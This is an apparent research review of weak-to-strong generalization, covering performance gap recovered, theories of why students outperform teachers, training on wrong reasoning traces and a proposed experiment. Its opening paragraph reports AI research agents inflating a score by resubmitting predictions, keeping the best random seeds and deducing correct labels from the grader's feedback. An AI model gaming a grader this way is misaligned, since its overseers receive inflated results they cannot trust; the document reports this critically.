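*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used a preference task, with a teacher of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

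The score is probably too high, because the agents could submit predictions for grading as often as they liked. Some kept the best of many random seeds. Others worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. The best method also worked on two new tasks, checking mathematics answers and checking code, while another worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried a third method on Claude Sonnet 4 with their production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

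A method can also reach a high PGR with little help from the teacher. One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The search uses no labels, so it doesn't show which end of the direction means "better". A majority of the teacher's labels decides that, and a teacher that is right only slightly more than half the time could be enough to decide it correctly. The student still trains on the teacher's labels afterwards, with more weight on those that agree with the direction.

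### Labels that point to what the student already represents

Training pushes a student towards all of the teacher's labels, including the wrong ones, so it isn't obvious how the student can outperform the teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model already represents the right concept, and that the labels only need to indicate which concept to use.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" (Burns et al., 2023) tested how training on a weak teacher's flawed labels affects a large model's activations. It used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the activations without changing the model. On a selection of the language tasks, probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. They averaged 78% when the large model had first trained on the teacher's flawed labels, which had made the correct concept easier to read from the activations. Full fine-tuning on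 correct labels reached 82%.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a version of this idea for small neural networks. In its model, a task depends on one direction in a space of $d$ dimensions, and pretraining has narrowed the search for that direction to $s$ of them. The number of examples the student then needs from the teacher grows roughly as $s^{3/2}$, regardless of $d$. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $s = 100$, that is on the order of 1,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

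The proof guarantees only that the student's error falls to the level of the teacher's, so it explains why a limited number of flawed labels can be enough, but not how the student becomes more accurate than the teacher on that task. It also assumes that pretraining has already narrowed the range of concepts the student might learn. Otherwise, the student would have to learn the concept from the labels, and would be more likely to learn their errors too.

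The language tasks may have been especially easy in this respect, because similar questions probably appeared in the pretraining data. To check this, Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer model that had learned from images without labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet.

### Mistakes that are hard to fit

The student may also be unable to copy the teacher's mistakes without making others. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, observe that a good student usually gives similar examples the same label. Suppose the teacher mislabels one film review but correctly labels three paraphrases of it. A student that gives all four the same label must disagree with the teacher either once or three times. Training favours disagreeing once, which corrects the mistake.

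Their condition for this is called expansion. Within one class, let $B$ be the examples that the teacher labels wrongly and $A$ those it labels correctly. For a set $U$ of wrongly labelled examples, let $\mathcal{N}(U)$ be all their neighbours, such as paraphrases. Expansion requires that

$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B) \quad \text{whenever } P(U \mid B) > q,$$

where $c$ and $q$ are constants. Suppose the teacher mislabels 250 of 1,000 examples and $c$ is 1. Any 50 of the mislabelled examples are a fifth of $B$, so their neighbours must include more than a fifth of $A$, or over 150 correctly labelled examples. A student that treats neighbours alike can copy those 50 mistakes only by getting more than 150 other examples wrong.

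The argument assumes that the teacher is wrong on fewer than half of the examples in each class. If most of an example's neighbours have the same wrong label, the preference for consistency spreads the mistake instead of correcting it. The student's representation matters too. Lang and colleagues describe a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing more, but one that starts from pretrained sentence representations does better than the rule.

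Burns and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Larger students agreed less often with the teacher's mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to memorise them.

In written solutions, this would make an isolated arithmetic slip hard to fit, but not a mistake the teacher repeats, such as always allowing a leading zero.

### Errors that average out

A third explanation treats the teacher's mistakes as noise. In an example from *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025), the teacher identifies the brand of a car in a picture by the car's shape, and the student identifies it by the logo. The teacher's mistakes have almost nothing to do with the logo, so they look random to the student. The paper shows that the error they cause is proportional to $d_s/N$, where $d_s$ is the number of dimensions in the student's features and $N$ is the number of examples the teacher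 labels.

More teacher-labelled examples can harm a student that is able to express the teacher's mistakes. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analysed a teacher and student that are identical linear models. The student outperforms the teacher only when the number of labels falls in certain ranges, because too few labels contain too little signal and too many let the student reproduce the teacher's noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models in which the student's advantage also disappeared as the number of teacher-labelled examples grew.

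The length of training has a similar effect. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, split the teacher's output into separate patterns. After training for time $t$, the student has copied a share

$$1 - e^{-\psi_i t}$$

of pattern $i$, where $\psi_i$ measures how easily the student learns that pattern. Suppose the true concept has $\psi = 1$ and the teacher's error has $\psi = 0.01$. At $t = 5$, the student has copied 99% of the concept and 5% of the error. At $t = 500$, it has copied 99% of the error as well.

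Stopping training at the right time can reduce the student's error to about the square of the teacher's, and the same paper proves that no larger reduction is possible in its model. On a scale where ignoring the input gives an error of 1, a teacher with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error of about 0.01. Without early stopping, the student ends up the same as its teacher.

Burns and colleagues saw this kind of decline in language models. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy on the preference task often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Stopping training at the peak raised PGR by about 5 points on that task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. In the simulations in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), the student's accuracy also often fell after an early peak, sometimes below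 the teacher's.

Averaging cannot supply features the teacher lacks altogether. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) shows that these missing features limit how well the student can perform, however many labels it gets. In that analysis, the student learns about the task only from the teacher. A pretrained language model might supply the missing features from its own knowledge.

### Training on a weak model's wrong traces

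Unlike a label, a reasoning trace can be partly right. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) extended weak-to-strong generalisation to reasoning, but trained on a selected set of high-quality data. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) trained on traces without this selection, and also tested training on only the wrong ones.

Their teachers were small Qwen2.5 models that had already learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. Each teacher wrote one trace for each of the harder MATH training problems. Larger models then trained on all the traces, only the correct ones or only the wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA, with the last column calculated from the averages:

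| Student | Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | All traces | Correct only | Wrong only | Gain retained with wrong only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1.5B | 30.9% | 30.7% | 45.6% | 50.8% | 43.8% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7B | 50.5% | 35.9% | 50.0% | 53.2% | 50.3% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 14B | 54.7% | 38.9% | 58.7% | 59.8% | 55.9% | 81% |

(The paper's text gives 53.5% for the 14B student with correct traces, but its benchmark scores average 53.2%.)

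Training on wrong traces raised every student's average score by at least 13 points, but only the 7B student clearly beat its teacher. The 14B student tied with its teacher, and the 32B student finished about a point ahead. The last two teachers were weaker than their students only in size, since they scored about 15 points higher than the students did before training.

Yuan and colleagues measure success with a version of performance gap recovered (PGR) in which the ceiling is the student's performance after reinforcement learning. Their best-known figure, 94%, is for the 7B student on MATH, trained only on correct traces. When trained only on wrong traces, the same student recovered about 61% of the gap across the four mathematics benchmarks combined. The 14B student trained on wrong traces kept 83% of the gain it made with correct ones, but it recovered none of the gap to its ceiling because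 its teacher started so far ahead of it.

Correct traces still gave the best average for all three students, and adding the wrong ones lowered it by 1 to 5 points. Much of the difference between correct and wrong traces comes from the AMC, a competition with only 40 problems and one attempt at each. Students trained on correct traces solved 8, 3 and 6 more of these problems than those trained on wrong ones. Without the AMC, training on wrong traces gives 81%, 88% and 94% of the gain from correct ones. But all three students did better on the AMC with correct traces, so correctness may matter more on competition problems.

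The comparison also has two familiar weaknesses. Each problem has only one trace, so the correct and wrong sets contain entirely different problems, and those in the wrong set are probably harder. The prompt for the smallest teachers didn't ask them to box their answers, so more of their traces may have been mislabelled as wrong.

Whether the teacher had reasoning training mattered more than its accuracy. On the AMC, a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher with reasoning training scored 27.5%, and a 32-billion-parameter teacher without it scored 42.5%. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 40.0% before training. Its score rose to 52.5% after training on all of the small teacher's traces but stayed at 40.0% after training on the large teacher's traces.

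One printed example shows a student avoiding its teacher's mistake. The problem reduces to finding the last digit of

$$2^{10} + 3^{10} + \cdots + 11^{10}.$$

The teacher sets up this sum correctly but takes the last digit of $5^{10}$ to be 0 instead of 5, so it answers 0 when the correct answer is 5. The untrained student uses a wrong formula and answers 9. After training on the teacher's traces, the student sets up the same sum as the teacher and correctly answers 5. We would expect this if isolated slips are hard to fit, but it is a single chosen example.

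### Failed action sequences

Agents produce a different kind of wrong trace, a sequence of actions that fails to complete a task. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Llama-2-7B generate successful and failed sequences for Llama-2-13B in three simulated environments: an online shop, a set of science experiments and a household.

They merge the sequences for each task into a tree. Two attempts share a path as long as they take the same actions in similar situations, and split where their actions first differ. If one branch leads to success and the other to failure, the action at the split is probably important.

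One version of the method turns these splits into preference pairs for DPO, so the student learns to favour the better branch. The other searches the tree for a good path, which the student then learns to imitate. At each split, the search chooses the action with the highest value of

$$\frac{r}{c} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{\log C}{c}},$$

where $r$ is the total reward from earlier visits to that action, $c$ is the number of those visits, $C$ is the total number of visits and $\gamma$ is a constant. The first term favours actions that have worked, and the second favours those the search has rarely tried. Failures therefore steer the search, but the student doesn't imitate them.

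| Model | Shop | Science | Household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, trained on expert examples | 47.1 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
| Strong model, trained on expert examples | 51.0 | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Strong model, preference pairs from the tree | 53.2 | 55.4 | 56.0 |
| Strong model, best paths from the tree | 56.9 | 58.2 | 57.5 |
| Ceiling | 58.3 | 56.9 | 59.0 |

With the weak model as the baseline, the best paths recover 88%, 108% and 89% of the performance gap (PGR). But the strong model trained only on expert examples already recovers 35%, 79% and 47%, so much of the recovery doesn't depend on the weak model's attempts.

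The environment gives every sequence its true score, so the teacher isn't the only source of supervision. The student learns from a weak model's exploration and a reliable grader, which is easier than learning from flawed labels.

The tree itself seems to help. In the household environment, a Llama-3-8B student scored 59.7 before this training, 60.4 after training on random pairs of better and worse sequences, and 61.9 after training on pairs from the tree. In the science environment, the best-path method's score rose from 57.6 with five sequences per tree to 58.2 with six, then fell to 54.9 with seven. To measure what the failures contribute, one could build the trees from successful sequences alone and repeat the search.

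### Did the students learn anything from the teacher?

A student can improve because the traces contain something new to it or because they prompt it to use an ability it already has. Several results suggest that existing ability explains much of the improvement in Yuan and colleagues' experiments.

Before training, the 7B student scored 14.1% on GPQA, well below chance, so it must often have failed to give a readable choice. Training on wrong traces raised the score to 35.9%, and some of that gain probably came from learning to finish an answer properly.

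The same student also improved more without any teacher. Reinforcement learning on its own attempts raised its average on the four mathematics benchmarks to 54.6%, compared with 45.8% after training on wrong traces. Its attempts were graded only as correct or incorrect, so the solutions must have come from the model itself. Qwen2.5 models are also unusually easy to improve, since even random rewards helped one of them in the earlier mathematics test.

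The teacher did contribute something, because traces from the small reasoning-trained teacher helped more than those from the large teacher without such training. The contribution may have been a habit of working in longer, more careful steps, which the student could already follow but rarely used.

A direct test would compare the teacher's wrong traces with the student's own, using the same problems and traces of similar number and length:

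| Condition | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| No training, but a prompt with a few worked examples in the required format | A large gain means that prompting is enough to draw out the ability |
| Training on the student's own wrong traces | A further gain needs no teacher |
| Training on the teacher's wrong traces | A lead over the student's own traces comes from the teacher |
| Training on the teacher's wrong traces, reworded by the student with the errors left in | If the lead remains, it comes from the content and not the wording |

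Yuan and colleagues do not report the second condition, which matters most because the weak teacher would be unnecessary if the student's own wrong traces worked equally well.

Repeated sampling is a check that needs fewer resources. If the trained student mainly solves problems that it could already solve once in many attempts before training, then training has made an existing ability more reliable. Much of the gain in Yu and colleagues' main experiment was of this kind.

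The clearest evidence that the student learned from the teacher would be knowledge it could not have got elsewhere. A researcher could invent a mathematical operation, train only the weak teacher to use it, and collect traces in which the teacher applies it correctly but makes other mistakes. If a student trained on these traces can use the operation on new problems that don't define it, the student must have learned it from the traces.

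## How far the weak-to-strong analogy holds for all-wrong sets

TTT-Consolidate, which trains a model briefly on wrong traces before it answers, looks a lot like weak-to-strong generalisation. About half of the wrong traces come from a model smaller than the learner, yet the learner solves some problems for which every trace was wrong. Wu and colleagues use the term, but in an appendix on their controls they claim only that the method can "recover from unsuccessful trajectories and arrive at an improved solution". Such recovery requires neither a weak teacher nor a strong student. This narrower claim fits the evidence better, although they still refer to "weak-to-strong gains" in another appendix.

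### Comparing the experiments point by point

The table compares TTT-Consolidate with OpenAI's original experiment and with the one in which Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned students on only a smaller teacher's wrong traces.

| | Burns and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues, wrong traces only | Wu and colleagues, all-wrong sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who teaches | One smaller model | One smaller model with reasoning training | Five models, two of them stronger than either learner |
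| What the learner receives | Mostly labels | One written solution per problem | Eight written solutions per problem |
| Final answers in the training material | Usually right on tasks with two options | Always wrong | Always wrong |
| Test problems | New ones | New ones | The problem the learner has just trained on |
| What lasts | The new weights | The new weights | Nothing, since each problem gets a fresh adapter |
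| Where correct answers enter | Training the teacher | Training the teacher and picking out the wrong traces | Frontier models' solutions and picking out the wrong traces |

At test time, most of the traces in TTT-Consolidate come from weak models. Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote half, the original versions of the two learners wrote 35%, and two stronger models wrote the remaining 14%.

The learners had much stronger supervision earlier, when the outer loop taught them how to use wrong traces. Their practice traces came from Qwen3-4B and three larger models, so the 1.7-billion-parameter learner never practised on a weaker model's work. The target solutions came from frontier models. The reinforcement learning version starts from a model trained this way, so it also benefits from that supervision. OpenAI's experiment imitates a situation in which no such supervision is available.

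Assembling an all-wrong set also requires a reference answer for every problem, which people supervising a system more capable than themselves would often not have. Yuan and colleagues' wrong-only experiment also needs reference answers, but their version with unfiltered traces does not.

In ordinary weak-to-strong generalisation, the student learns only from problems other than the ones it is tested on. With TTT-Consolidate, training on traces from other problems left the model less accurate than no update. This control is a harsh test, but it shows no sign of generalisation in the usual sense.

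### A teacher that is usually right

A weak teacher's mistakes normally have correct labels around them, and this is what lets the student correct them. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, restate an error bound from the expansion theory of Lang and colleagues. One term in the bound measures how often the student treats similar examples differently, and it carries the factor

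$$\frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha},$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of the teacher's labels that are wrong. The factor is 0.25 when 10% are wrong and 4 when 40% are wrong. It grows without limit as $\alpha$ approaches one half, and beyond that the theorem doesn't apply. In an all-wrong set, every final answer is wrong, so $\alpha$ is 1.

Practical methods depend on the same condition. Shi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer each mathematics problem ten times and kept the problems on which enough answers agreed. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter student on what was left. On MATH, the performance gap recovered (PGR) rose from 36% without the filter to 113% when at least 70% of the answers had to agree. It fell to −13% when all ten had to agree, perhaps because the filter then removed too many hard problems.

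The filter needs no reference answers, because agreement usually indicates that an answer is right. Among all-wrong sets, however, it would wrongly favor those in which the traces repeat the same mistake.

A teacher that is wrong too often can harm its student. Yuan and colleagues' smallest teacher, with 0.5 billion parameters, solved 32.2% of a set of MATH problems. Training a 7-billion-parameter student on all of this teacher's traces lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2%. But training on only the wrong traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher raised the score to 70.2%. The quality of the wrong traces therefore seems to matter more than the fact that their answers are wrong.

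### A PGR for all-wrong sets

One can calculate a PGR for TTT-Consolidate by taking majority voting, which scores 0% on these sets, as the floor and the learner's own thinking mode as the ceiling. Using the averages over ten benchmarks:

$$\text{PGR}_{1.7\text{B}} = \frac{23.6 - 0}{28.5 - 0} \approx 0.83, \qquad \text{PGR}_{4\text{B}} = \frac{40.8 - 0}{46.7 - 0} \approx 0.87.$$

The second figure becomes 0.90 when calculated using the 4.5-point gap that Wu and colleagues give in their text. If every question counts equally, the two figures drop to 0.63 and 0.67.

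Even the lower figures would be respectable in a weak-to-strong experiment, but the floor here is zero only because the researchers selected traces that were wrong. It would also be zero for a very capable teacher.

With a floor of zero, the PGR is the learner's score divided by the ceiling, so a learner can get a high PGR without using the traces. On GPQA, the developers' own scores for the original 4-billion-parameter model with thinking turned off would give a PGR of 0.75 with no traces or training, compared with 0.44 for TTT-Consolidate.

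A more realistic floor is the five source models' average accuracy before filtering for failures. In thinking mode, two of them score 28.5% and 46.7%. If Qwen3-30B-A3B only matches the better of these and the other two models solve nothing, the average is 24%. That floor gives a PGR of about −0.2 for the smaller learner and 0.74 for the larger one. The true floor is probably higher, which would lower both figures.

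Thinking mode is not a proper ceiling either, because it involves no training on correct labels. On ArXivMath, the larger learner scores higher than thinking mode and gets a PGR of 2.3. On Apex, neither learner solves anything in thinking mode, so the formula divides by zero. The closest counterpart to the original ceiling would be an adapter trained on eight correct traces for the same problem, but its score would mostly measure copying.

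PGR ignores the student's starting point, so it can mislead in ordinary experiments too. The student that the 0.5-billion-parameter teacher made worse still has a PGR of 0.41 on MATH.

### The best case for the analogy

The analogy is much stronger if the labels are the steps of a solution rather than its final answer. In the counting problem from the start, the three wrong traces contain nine counts, only three of which are wrong. The teacher's error rate is then one third, and the factor in the bound is 2. An all-wrong set can therefore have mostly correct labels at the step level, where the learning takes place. The theorem doesn't cover steps that depend on each other, so this is a reason to expect some correction but doesn't prove it.

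There is also some evidence that written steps matter in weak-to-strong training. When Shi and colleagues trained the student on GSM8K problems, the PGR was 7% with written solutions and −6% with bare answers. But the teacher was far less accurate without written steps (14.6% versus 74.8%), so most of the bare answers may have been wrong. The MATH comparison is unreliable because its baselines for bare answers are identical to those for GSM8K.

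The strongest result for the analogy comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher of Yuan and colleagues. The teacher scored 59.0% on MATH, the student trained on its wrong traces scored 70.2%, and the same student after reinforcement learning scored 80.2%. The PGR is (70.2 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0), or 0.53. The floor here is the teacher's actual score, and the student's PGR before training was only 0.06, so nearly all of the recovery came from training. On the AMC problems, the PGR was already 0.42 before training and rose only to 0.50. Correct answers still entered the process indirectly, through the teacher's own training.

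TTT-Consolidate comes closest to the analogy with its larger learner, since 86% of that learner's traces come from models no stronger than it is. The larger learner also scores 17 points higher than the smaller one (40.8% against 23.6%). This is consistent with a stronger student getting more out of the same weak material, but it may only reflect general ability, since the two models differ by 18 points in thinking mode.

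### When the wrong traces come from stronger models

If learning from wrong traces depended on the learner being stronger than the model that wrote them, a weak learner should gain little from a strong model's failures. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested a similar case in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*. They cut off the traces of 12 reasoning models at many points and had two small models continue them. The table gives the small models' accuracy, averaged over the cut-off points. "Alone" means without a trace.

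| Task | Phi-3-Mini: correct traces | Wrong traces | Alone | Llama-3.2-1B: correct traces | Wrong traces | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 53.0% | 18.5% | 21.4% | 36.1% | 6.8% | 20.5% |
| GPQA | 57.0% | 22.4% | 27.0% | 52.5% | 23.7% | 25.3% |
| LSAT (law school admission test) | 51.2% | 12.2% | 20.3% | 43.9% | 12.1% | 19.8% |

The small models scored 33 points lower on average with wrong traces than with correct ones, and lower than with no trace in all six comparisons. This doesn't prove that the wrong traces did harm, because they come from problems that the strong models failed, which are harder. The LSAT scores are stronger evidence because they are below what guessing would give, which is at least 20%, so the small models probably adopted many of the wrong options.

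Some models' wrong traces were much more useful than others'. On MATH, the small models averaged 27.6% accuracy when continuing wrong traces from QwQ-32B and 3.3% with those from Magistral-Small. Models whose correct traces were easy to continue also tended to write more useful wrong ones (rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.81). Roytburg and colleagues doubt that formatting errors explain this, since accuracy fell whichever model wrote the traces. But QwQ solved only 40% of the MATH problems in their tests, while the other 11 models solved 79% to 96%. Many of its "wrong" traces may therefore be correct solutions that the grader missed.

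GPT-OSS-120B solved the most MATH problems, but its wrong traces ranked ninth of 12 in how much they helped. Stronger models wrote 14% of the traces in TTT-Consolidate, and this ranking is a reason not to assume that those traces produced most of the gain.

These small models read the traces but did not train on them, so the result is not a direct counterpart to TTT-Consolidate. It does suggest that a weak model could check traces instead of writing them. Phi-3-Mini solved about a fifth of the MATH problems alone, yet it judged whether stronger models' solutions contained a planted error with 87% balanced accuracy (50% is chance). On GPQA, its balanced accuracy was only 57%.

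### An experiment that would earn the name

A fair test needs a learner that is clearly stronger than its teacher and has no help from anything stronger than itself:

1. Choose a teacher with about 1.5 billion parameters and a learner with about 14 billion.
2. Have the teacher attempt each new problem eight times. Keep every problem on which all eight attempts fail, check the reference answers by hand, and use exactly those eight traces.
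3. Train the outer loop using only the teacher's solutions to other problems, filtered by agreement. Use reference answers to select and grade the test problems, but never for training.
4. Compare the learner after training on the wrong traces with the same learner solving each problem from scratch, using the same total compute.
5. Repeat the test with the learner's own wrong traces, to see whether the weak teacher contributes anything.

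The floor should be the teacher's accuracy on further attempts at the same problems, which will usually be above zero. For the ceiling, one could train the outer loop on frontier solutions and keep everything else the same. Suppose the teacher scores 5%, the fresh solve 30%, the learner with wrong traces 38% and the ceiling 50%. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.73, but the fresh solve alone gives 0.56. The relevant figure is the share of the gap between the fresh solve and the ceiling that the traces close, which is 8 of 20 points, or 40%.

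If the two methods disagree on about a fifth of the problems, the test needs roughly 600 problems to detect a 5-point gain reliably. To test whether the learning lasts, one could also train a single adapter on all the failed problems and try it on new ones.

An easier first step would use existing data. Wu and colleagues have eight attempts by Qwen2.5-1.5B at each of their 1,645 questions, so the attempts at questions where all eight failed form natural all-wrong sets from one weak teacher. Running the 4-billion-parameter learner on those sets would remove the stronger models' traces and the selection, but the learner's earlier training would still include frontier solutions.
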